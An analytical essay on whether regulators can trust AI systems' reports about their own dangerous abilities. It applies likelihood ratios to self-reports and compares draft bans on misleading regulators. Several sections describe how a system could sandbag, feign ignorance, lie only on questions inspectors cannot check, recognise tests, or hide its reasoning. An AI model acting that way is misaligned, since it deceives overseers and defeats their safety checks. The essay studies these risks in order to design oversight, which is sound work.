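Nuclear inspectors can use a plant's declaration without assuming it is exact, because they know roughly how large its errors could be. A regulator could treat a model's self-report the same way. Even an unreliable report can change a regulator's estimate of how likely a dangerous ability is, if the regulator knows how often such reports are wrong and in which direction.

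### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A regulator wants to know whether a new system can break into a certain kind of server without help. Going by similar systems, the regulator puts the chance at 20% before asking. The system is honest, but its self-knowledge is imperfect. Systems like it say yes in 70% of cases when they have the ability and in 10% of cases when they lack it. Among 1,000 such systems, the answers would look like this:

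| | Says yes | Says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Lacks the ability | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 systems that report not having the ability, 60 do have it, so a negative report lowers the estimated chance that a system has the ability from 20% to about 8%. Of the 220 that report having it, 140 do, so a positive report raises the estimate from 20% to about 64%.

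Doctors use the same calculation to interpret medical tests. They divide the chance of a result in people who have a condition by its chance in people who don't, which gives a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the test is uninformative, as *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains. In the example, the ratio for a denial is 30% / 90%, or one third, and the ratio for an admission is 70% / 10%, or 7. The rule for updating is

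odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by one third gives 0.083, which is a probability of about 8%, and multiplying by 7 gives 1.75, which is about 64%.

The ratios measure how accurately the system reports its own abilities. They don't depend on the starting probability, but the final probability does. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, lists the difficulty of estimating the starting probability as one of the method's limitations. If only 2% of similar systems could break into the server, an admission would raise the probability to 12.5%, so seven out of eight admissions would be honest mistakes.

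### When a yes is worth more than a no

Models tend to overrate their chances on particular tasks, while some of the newest underrate their general ability. The direction of the error determines which answer is more informative. This table keeps the starting estimate of 20% and varies the system:

| Invented system | Says yes when it has the ability | Says yes when it lacks it | Estimate after a denial | Estimate after an admission |
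|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 70% | 10% | 8% | 64% |
| Underestimates itself | 20% | 2% | 17% | 71% |
| Overestimates itself | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
| Denies everything | 0% | 0% | 20% | Never happens |

A system that underestimates itself will probably deny having an ability whether or not it has it, so its denial barely changes a regulator's estimate. It seldom claims an ability, and when it does it is usually right. A regulator who fears that a system underestimates its hacking skills should therefore take an admission seriously and give a denial little weight. If a system overestimates itself, its denial is the more informative answer.

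Some real models come close to the last row. *Strangers to Themselves* asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The model answered 0% for every subject, although its measured rate varied. Models' predictions about themselves were on average 19 percentage points too low across all the tests, and 42 points too low in the tests of dangerous tendencies.

Such denials may come straight from training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced language models' statements about being conscious or not, using small models whose training data had been published. The standard denial was almost absent from the text that the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that taught them to act as assistants. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence about a speaker's state only if it refers to that speaker and depends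 on that state. A denial that training would produce whether or not it was true fails this requirement, and so does an admission produced the same way.

The largest of these models had only 1.4 billion parameters, and nobody can check whether a model is conscious. But the argument also applies to abilities that testers can check. If a developer trains a model to answer that it has no hacking skill, it will give that answer whether or not it has the skill, so the answer will have a likelihood ratio of 1.

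Asking a different kind of question can recover some information. *Strangers to Themselves* also tested models on pairs of situations, asking in which one they were more likely to show a certain behaviour. A model that denies everything still has to choose one. These choices correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct questions. But the model only ranks the two situations, so a regulator would still not know how often the behaviour occurs in either.

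Admissions are useful only if false ones are rare. The underestimating system in the table gives a false yes in 2% of cases. If that figure were 10%, an admission would raise the estimate to only 33%, and if it were 20%, an admission would not change the estimate. Methods that encourage models to confess can produce many false admissions.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the add-on that Shenoy and colleagues built to make models describe their trained habits. They used seven models, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. The add-on's success ranged from almost perfect to zero. Where it failed, more than 95% of the models' reports described behaviours they did not have. An inspector who did not already know the hidden behaviour could not have told the failures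 from the successes. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it requires the data that the developer used to fine-tune the model.

### Asking more than once

If two systems with independent errors both denied that a model had the ability, the regulator could multiply by one third twice, and the estimate would fall to about 3%. Two copies of the same model do not have independent errors, because they have the same weights and training text. If the second copy repeated the first copy's answer 90% of the time and answered afresh otherwise, two denials would leave the estimate at about 7%, barely lower than after one denial.

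Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repeated answers help. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions with numerical answers that people can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million replies. They then divided each model's error into a part that all its answers to a question shared and a part that varied between answers. The shared part made up about 91% of the variation in error for the typical model. If ρ is this share, N answers are worth

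N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Two answers from one model are worth about 1.05, and thirty are worth about 1.10. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and free of any shared bias, it would have fallen by at least 74%.

Letting the copies discuss the question did not help either. Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. If several copies of a model discussed its abilities and all reached the same conclusion, their agreement would give a regulator almost no evidence that the conclusion was correct.

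Asking a different company's model gives a regulator limited extra evidence, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of real events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

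A regulator might instead use one model to judge another's report. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes.

None of these experiments asked models about their own abilities. The overlap could be worse for those questions, because models seem to describe themselves using a shared picture of AI assistants. If that picture is out of date, every model that relies on it will make the same mistake.

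A test of the system is better evidence than another opinion because it can be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a test finds the ability in 60% of the systems that have it and never finds it in systems that lack it. If the fairly accurate system denies the ability and then fails the test, the estimated chance that it has the ability falls from 8% to about 3%, as it would after an independent second denial. But the test must not miss the ability for the same reason that the system wrongly denies it. If the system gives up early because it believes the task is beyond it, both results come from the same mistake.

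### Errors that a regulator can measure

Suppose that the systems are no longer all honest, and that one with the ability has a one-in-four chance of hiding it. Of the 200 systems with the ability, 50 lie. Of the other 150, 45 sincerely deny it, because 30% of honest systems with the ability fail to recognise it. Together with the 720 systems that correctly say no, this makes 815 denials, 95 of them false. The chance that a system has the ability despite denying it is therefore about 12%, up from 8% when all the systems were honest. If tests later prove a denial false, the chance that it was a lie is 50 in 95, or slightly more than half.

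Lying also makes repeated questions less useful, because a system that hides its ability once will probably hide it again. Even if the honest errors were independent, two denials would leave the estimate at about 9% instead of 3%.

A regulator can measure how often systems make honest errors. Testers would choose abilities that they have already confirmed or ruled out, ask systems whether they have them, and count the right and wrong answers. This could produce figures like the 70% and 10% in the example. Once the regulator knows these figures, the errors do limited harm, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too low is still useful to someone who knows that it does.

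Lies are harder to measure in this way. A system can hide an untested ability by answering every checkable question honestly and lying only about that ability. A hundred correct answers would be equally likely from this system and an honest one, so they would leave a one-in-four chance of concealment unchanged. The MASK benchmark has the same weakness, since a model can also lie in reply to the benchmark's neutral questions.

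To lie selectively in this way, a system has to guess which questions the regulator can check and know that it has the ability in question. Poor self-knowledge therefore makes both lying and honest reporting harder. But a regulator can't assume that a system is too ignorant to lie, because most models are better than chance at telling which tasks they can do.

### From easy questions to dangerous ones

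Measured error rates are useful only if they also apply to the questions that matter. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a case where the error changes direction. They gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that the guess would be right to within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables.

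| Margin allowed | Stated chance of being right | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |

A regulator who had seen only the easiest questions would conclude that models understate their chances of answering correctly by 11.5 points. If the regulator then added 11.5 points to the models' estimate on the hardest questions, it would rise to about 46%, even further from the true figure. The problem was much smaller in reasoning models, whose stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for other models.

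These models were judging a guess they had just made, and forecasts about hacking might differ. If those forecasts followed the same pattern, a model would overrate itself while a task was too hard for it and underrate itself once the task had become easy, so its denials that it could hack would become least reliable just as it became dangerous.

A related experiment, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), tried to predict which of a model's answers were reliable. The researchers set a cut-off using easy questions and then applied it to harder ones. For a Qwen model, the answers that passed had an error risk of about 23%, well above the limit the researchers had set. A cut-off based on hard questions rejected nearly every answer to the easy questions. The researchers concluded that setting a correct cut-off requires examples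 as difficult as the questions it will be used on.

The most informative question can also change with the task. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves in several ways. The models' ratings of their effort best predicted failure on tasks that required a lot of reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence were better predictors on tasks that relied on recall. A regulator who chose questions that worked well on trivia might therefore have poor ones to ask about a long cyberattack.

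A model may also answer checkable questions well because someone gave it the information. In Yin, Liang and colleagues' *LADDER* (2026), models accurately repeated the performance figures they were given but had trouble assessing themselves reliably from experience. Self-assessments that looked accurate did not necessarily predict the models' later performance. Training has similar limits. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tracks accuracy only on questions close to the training data.

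Finally, regulators have few examples of dangerous abilities to learn from. Suppose testers have found the ability in only ten earlier systems, and seven of them had admitted it. The best estimate of the admission rate is 70%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Over that range, the estimated probability that a new system has the ability after denying it could be anywhere from 2% to 15%, even if every system is honest and the new one resembles the old ones. For a tendency such as resisting shutdown, there may be no confirmed cases.

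### Real and feigned ignorance

A system that lacks an ability and one that hides it can give exactly the same answers. Someone who speaks French can pretend not to by looking blank or asking for a translation, as a person without French would. If the imitation is perfect, every reply is equally likely from either person, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and more questions will not help.

Imperfect pretence can leave evidence. Psychologists who suspect a patient is faking memory loss sometimes use questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing will get about half of them right by guessing. On 100 questions, such a patient has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of getting 35 or fewer right. A score that low suggests the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them.

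Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models. The questions had ten options each, so guessing would give a score of 10%. When told to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below 10% in any of the four subjects. Two largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, did worse than usual, but mainly because it answered E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where the correct answer was E, it scored 33 percentage points higher than when it had not been told to underperform.

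The two models that had ignored the instruction could avoid correct answers when Cacioli told them to choose the least likely option. Their scores fell as low as 2% or 3%. So a very low score may reveal hidden knowledge, but an ordinary one doesn't show that a model is ignorant. Cacioli suggests looking for sudden shifts in which letters a model chooses. This requires honest answers from the model for comparison, which a regulator may not have if the model pretends in every test.

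More skilful pretence is harder to catch. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that evaluators could not reliably distinguish models that hid an ability from harmless ones. Lie detectors might help because they look for signs of deception in a model's reasoning or internal activity, not only in its answers. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of them and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They also found that many models other researchers had trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, which makes earlier results with such models hard to interpret.

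A regulator would therefore have to rely largely on judgement for the one-in-four chance of concealment, for example about how the developer trained the system and what the system might gain by hiding an ability. Two regulators could agree on every measured error rate and still interpret the same denial differently. After a denial, the estimate would be 8% for a regulator who was sure that the system was honest, and 15% for one who thought that half the systems with the ability would hide it.

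## Which forms of the ban still work?

Regulators who can't measure how often systems hide their abilities may still be able to enforce a ban on misleading them, depending on what it requires them to prove. The Beijing clause is one possible wording, and others depend less on what the system believed or how the regulator reacted.

### Four drafts and three systems

Four drafts cover most of the options:

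- The lying ban: no AI system may tell a regulator something that it believes to be false.
- The effects ban: no AI system may consistently cause regulators to misunderstand what it can do or is likely to do. This is close to the wording that IDAIS agreed in Beijing.
- The grounds rule: an AI system may make a claim about itself only if it has good grounds for the claim. Otherwise it must say that it does not know.
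- The proof duty: a developer must show what its system can do and would do, using evidence that does not rest on the system's word. The system's self-report is one input among others.

The idea behind the grounds rule comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). The proof duty follows IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a later meeting in Venice.

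To compare the drafts, suppose an inspector asks three systems whether they can break into a hospital's network without help. The unaware system can do it but sincerely says no. The hiding system can do it, knows it can, and says no. The overclaiming system can't do it but sincerely says yes. Software can't be fined, so a system's developer or the customer who instructed it would bear the penalty for a breach.

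| Draft | Unaware system | Hiding system | Overclaiming system | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying ban | No breach | System breaches | No breach | Evidence of what the system believed |
| Effects ban | System breaches if regulators keep believing it | System breaches if regulators keep believing it | System breaches if regulators keep believing it | A regulator's finding, and later proof that the finding was wrong |
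| Grounds rule | System breaches, unless misleading test results gave it grounds | System breaches | System breaches, unless misleading test results gave it grounds | The evidence the system had when it answered |
| Proof duty | Developer breaches if its evidence is inadequate | Developer breaches if its evidence is inadequate | No breach if the developer investigates the claim | Gaps in the developer's evidence |

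### Banning only lies

The lying ban seems the fairest draft, because only the system that is hiding something breaches it. It is also enforceable in some cases. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to say things it knows are false when an operator instructs it to and it judges the harm to be low. A comparison like MASK's can establish lies of this kind fairly easily, but not when the model has its own reason to hide the answer.

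Evans and colleagues distinguish an honest system from an undeluded one, whose beliefs are all true, and a truthful one, whose statements are all true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. The lying ban enforces only honesty, so a deluded system can comply while telling regulators falsehoods. Evans and colleagues warn that this would reward "strategic delusion", the cultivated ignorance described in an earlier section. They add that a developer might be able to change a system's beliefs temporarily, so that it sincerely denies an ability during the inspection and recovers the knowledge afterwards.

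Because of the way it is built, a system can also mislead an inspector without any part of it lying. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is false. We might say that the company lied, although she did not. If a product is made up of several AI agents, the agent that talks to the inspector may never have seen the logs of the agent that broke into a test server.

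Developers could also avoid the ban by building systems so hard to interpret that nobody can tell what the systems believe. One answer is to approve only designs whose honesty is easy to check. Evans and colleagues find this promising as part of a wider scheme, but they expect it would restrict developers' choice of models and might discourage some from taking part.

### Banning misleading effects

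The Beijing wording avoids the question of what the system believes, but it makes compliance depend partly on the regulator. Suppose the unaware system gives the same denial to two inspectors. One believes it and approves the system. The other knows how unreliable such denials are, orders tests and finds the ability. The system has misled only the first inspector. The word "able" in the clause reduces this problem, because a regulator can ask whether the system could mislead a typical inspector, but someone then has to decide how easily a typical inspector is fooled.

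Evans and colleagues considered judging falsehoods by the damage they do, but rejected that standard for general use. It requires tracing events long after the statement, and people often never find out that a falsehood misled them. Regulators are a somewhat easier case because they write down their findings, which an auditor can later compare with the facts. But the auditor can do this only once the facts are known. If a regulator found that a system would accept being shut down, the auditor might not learn that this was wrong until the system resisted.

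The effects ban's one clear advantage is that it covers sandbagging and carefully chosen truths that mislead inspectors. Neither would breach the lying ban or, on a literal reading, the grounds rule. Evans and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for misleading truths. The inspector can ask a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would consider the previous answer misleading. A system that has to answer truthfully would then have to admit that it was.

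Developers could game the effects ban by making their systems useless as sources of information. If a system qualifies every answer so heavily that regulators form no beliefs from it, it can't give them false ones.

The ban also treats the overclaiming system harshly, even though its exaggerated claim about hacking endangers nobody. But some overclaims are dangerous. If a system overstates its ability to recognise requests for help with a biological weapon, regulators may accept weaker safeguards than they should.

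### Grounds, or "I don't know"

*Truthful AI*, which covers AI statements in general, centrally proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evans and colleagues would have judges consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time could understand the subject, and how much certainty people expect in that field. The judges would not consider why the system made the statement. The acceptable risk of error would vary with the context and could fall as AI improves. Even a statement that is probably true could fail if the system expressed it with far too much confidence.

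This standard can fairly apply to the unaware system even though models can't yet judge their own hacking skills reliably, because a system can recognise that its answer is unreliable without knowing the right one. Research on models' poor self-knowledge is public, and a system could learn from it that flat denials are often wrong. It would then be negligent to answer a question about a hospital network with a flat "no", but not with "I don't know".

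If the developer's instructions wrongly state that the system failed a thorough test, however, the system has grounds for its answer, like the referee who relied on his linesmen. Evans and colleagues would impose no sanction when other sources have misled a system. In an inspection, though, those sources may well be the developer's own testers, so the exemption should cover the system's answer but not careless testing.

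A regulator would also need to say what counts as grounds. The system's own confidence should not count, since Yax and colleagues found that models can be highly confident of answers they reliably get wrong. That leaves evidence an outsider can check, such as test results or usage records. A good self-report would then mostly direct the inspector to that evidence. The grounds rule is much easier to enforce than the lying ban, because the regulator can compare the claim with the evidence without having to know what the system believed.

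The obvious way to game the rule is to answer "I don't know" to everything. Evans and colleagues note that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements would count as honest, undeluded and truthful. They compare the solution to a good system of logic, which should prove only true statements and be able to prove as many of them as possible. A truthful AI system should likewise say only true things and be able to say most of the true things people ask about.

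Regulators could encourage this by scoring systems on questions whose answers testers already know. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs w points and "I don't know" scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth

p − w(1 − p)

on average, so it pays to answer only when p is above w / (1 + w). With w = 9, the system should answer when it is more than 90% sure. A system that never answers would score 0, and the regulator could require a higher score than that.

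Developers can change how often a system abstains without improving its self-knowledge. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly but not meaningfully lower.

A system that is hiding something could also pass the scored questions and say "I don't know" only about the hospital network. That answer would be a lie, but proving it would require evidence of belief, which the grounds rule was supposed to make unnecessary. A simpler response is to treat "I don't know" as "possibly yes" and require someone to run tests to find out. Then a system would gain nothing by feigning ignorance.

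### Putting the duty on the developer

The Venice statement gives that duty to developers. Under its proposals, they must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Early-warning thresholds mark the level of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds need only limited testing.
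2. Above the thresholds, the developer must submit a high-confidence safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.
3. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer continues training or releases the model.
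4. After release, the developer monitors the system. Automatic checks can shut it down if someone uses it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

The statement does not mention asking a system about itself, so using the self-report as one input goes beyond the statement. Under the proof duty, if the developer offers only the system's denial, its evidence is inadequate whether the system is unaware or hiding something, so an inspector doesn't need to know which before acting. The system's state of mind would matter later, for example in deciding whether the developer can fix the problem with better information or has to retrain the system.

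The developer would also have to test the overclaiming system and explain why its "yes" was false. It couldn't simply dismiss the claim, because a regulator would have no way to know that the system was wrong.

### Proving that a system cannot do something

The main objection to the proof duty is that tests show what a system can do more reliably than what it can't. Suppose a system attempts a break-in 300 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. But if the true rate is one in a thousand, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. The result also applies only to the tools and prompts the developer used. A developer may therefore pass with a dangerous system, or struggle to prove that a system is harmless when it overstates its abilities.

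The Venice statement accepts part of this objection, saying that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and can't provide safety guarantees for advanced systems. Early-warning thresholds help, because a developer can test for easier skills that the dangerous ability requires. If a system can't exploit a well-known flaw in simple software, even with good tools and plenty of help, it is very unlikely to break into a hospital's network.

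This works only while systems keep failing the easier tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning they no longer register gains in ability. Once a system passes the easier tests, its developer has to argue that it would not misuse its abilities or could not do so unnoticed.

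### What Anthropic does with its model's word

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, makes this kind of argument about Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. In Section 2.7, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which it defines as the ability to deliberately undermine the checks it uses to evaluate and restrain them. This argument is the closest current practice comes to showing that a system would not break the Beijing clause.

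The argument applies to a system that hides something, but not to one that is unaware of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. He thinks the definition is too narrow because a system can do serious harm without intending to.

Mowshowitz reports that the models do badly on tests of reasoning without leaving a trace in their text, omitting things from their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. He thinks they probably do lack strong covert abilities for now, but he is sceptical of the evidence because a model with such abilities might recognise the tests. In section 2.16.1, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, it also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if it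 were wrong about this.

These are test results, so the model's answers to questions about itself seem to matter little to the argument. But its written reasoning, a kind of self-report produced without an interviewer, matters a good deal. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's case presumes this reasoning will reveal any misbehaviour. That presumption may already be weakening. Anthropic describes the newer Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing covert side tasks.

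Section 2.20 of the Risk Report relies more directly on a model's statements. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the assessment misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model first disclosed a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and then judged the section candid and largely faithful to the evidence.

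It also made three criticisms. One part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about its alignment, when it could have published a more abstract description. Anthropic published the report anyway, calling the criticisms fair and saying that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

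The praise is weak evidence, because a model with something to hide would praise the section too. The criticisms are more useful because someone with access to the company's records can check them. They also run against the company's interest, although a deceptive model might include a few modest criticisms to seem credible. An outside regulator could not verify the point about the redacted incident from the published text, but it would know what to ask for. This suggests that a model's statements in a safety case can be a reason to open an inquiry but shouldn't decide its outcome.

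Anthropic's own claims also need checking. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models, which about 50,000 people could access. Anthropic did not consider these platforms in its February 2026 risk report, and it has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". Anthropic says it found no clearly concerning misuse. The February rating appears to have been an honest mistake, and a proof duty would not have prevented it unless an auditor had asked about the contractor platforms.

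Outside reviewers have sometimes disagreed with Anthropic. The evaluator METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its argument that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic believed they had not.

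METR had extensive non-public data for the November review, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could have vetoed publication, and a regulator could hardly rely on a review that the developer had the right to suppress.

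A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic used to define its threshold for novel weapons by whether AI could "significantly help" dangerous actors. The August report defines it by whether AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but under a binding proof duty the regulator would have to decide whether to accept them.

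### The case that the ban is unworkable

A critic could argue that each draft either fails or stops being a ban on deception. The lying ban requires proof of what the system believed, and it rewards ignorance. The effects ban penalizes systems that are sincere but wrong, and it can't be enforced until the truth is known. The grounds rule gives systems a reason to claim ignorance. The proof duty does better, but it would work just as well if the system said nothing about itself. If the critic is right, governments should require evidence of safety and drop the ban on misleading regulators.

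The critic can add that the proof duty is circular. The Venice statement requires developers to show that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines, one of which prohibits deception. But a system able to deceive its developer could also corrupt the evidence that it is unable to deceive.

The best reply is that a rule against false reports still has a purpose even if no inspector ever interviews an AI system, because a developer's evidence about its systems increasingly depends on what AI models report about their own work and each other's. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. When Anthropic looked for misuse on the contractor platforms, a Claude model read the transcripts and chose which ones people should see.

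If Anthropic discovered that a model had successfully deceived its testers, the claim about covert capabilities would fail, and many of its other safety claims would fail with it. A regulator could make it a rule to suspend approval whenever a developer finds deliberate deception, until the developer produces new evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Such a rule would matter even if some lies went undetected.

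### The case that the ban is only weaker

Defenders of the ban can note that laws against fraud survive although many frauds go unpunished. They can also combine the drafts so that each covers another's gaps. Under the combined ban, the developer has to prove its case whatever the system says, which leaves less to gain from cultivated ignorance. An answer of "I don't know" leads to tests, so feigning ignorance doesn't earn approval. A flat denial without grounds is a breach even when nobody can tell whether it was a lie, and logs or actions that contradict the system's words can support a heavier penalty. Fault standards like those in the new AI laws could protect developers who made a reasonable mistake.

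On this view, poor self-reports deprive regulators of an easy source of information, but regulators can still enforce the rules. They lose least where testing is easiest, as with known software flaws.

The best reply is that the losses are greatest in situations no developer can stage, where a regulator has the least other evidence. As systems pass tests of what they can do, safety cases will depend more on claims about what they would do. The combined drafts would then catch careless statements about a system's abilities but miss mistaken or dishonest ones about how it would behave in a crisis.

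A "weaker" ban also fits badly with the idea of a red line, which is supposed to hold without exception. Anthropic can conclude only that the risk from its models is low, and Mowshowitz notes that the boundaries between "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition. A regulator could accept a small, stated chance that a system is misleading everyone, as nuclear inspectors accept a margin of error in their measurements. But it would have to decide how small that chance must be, and no one yet has a reliable way to measure the chance.
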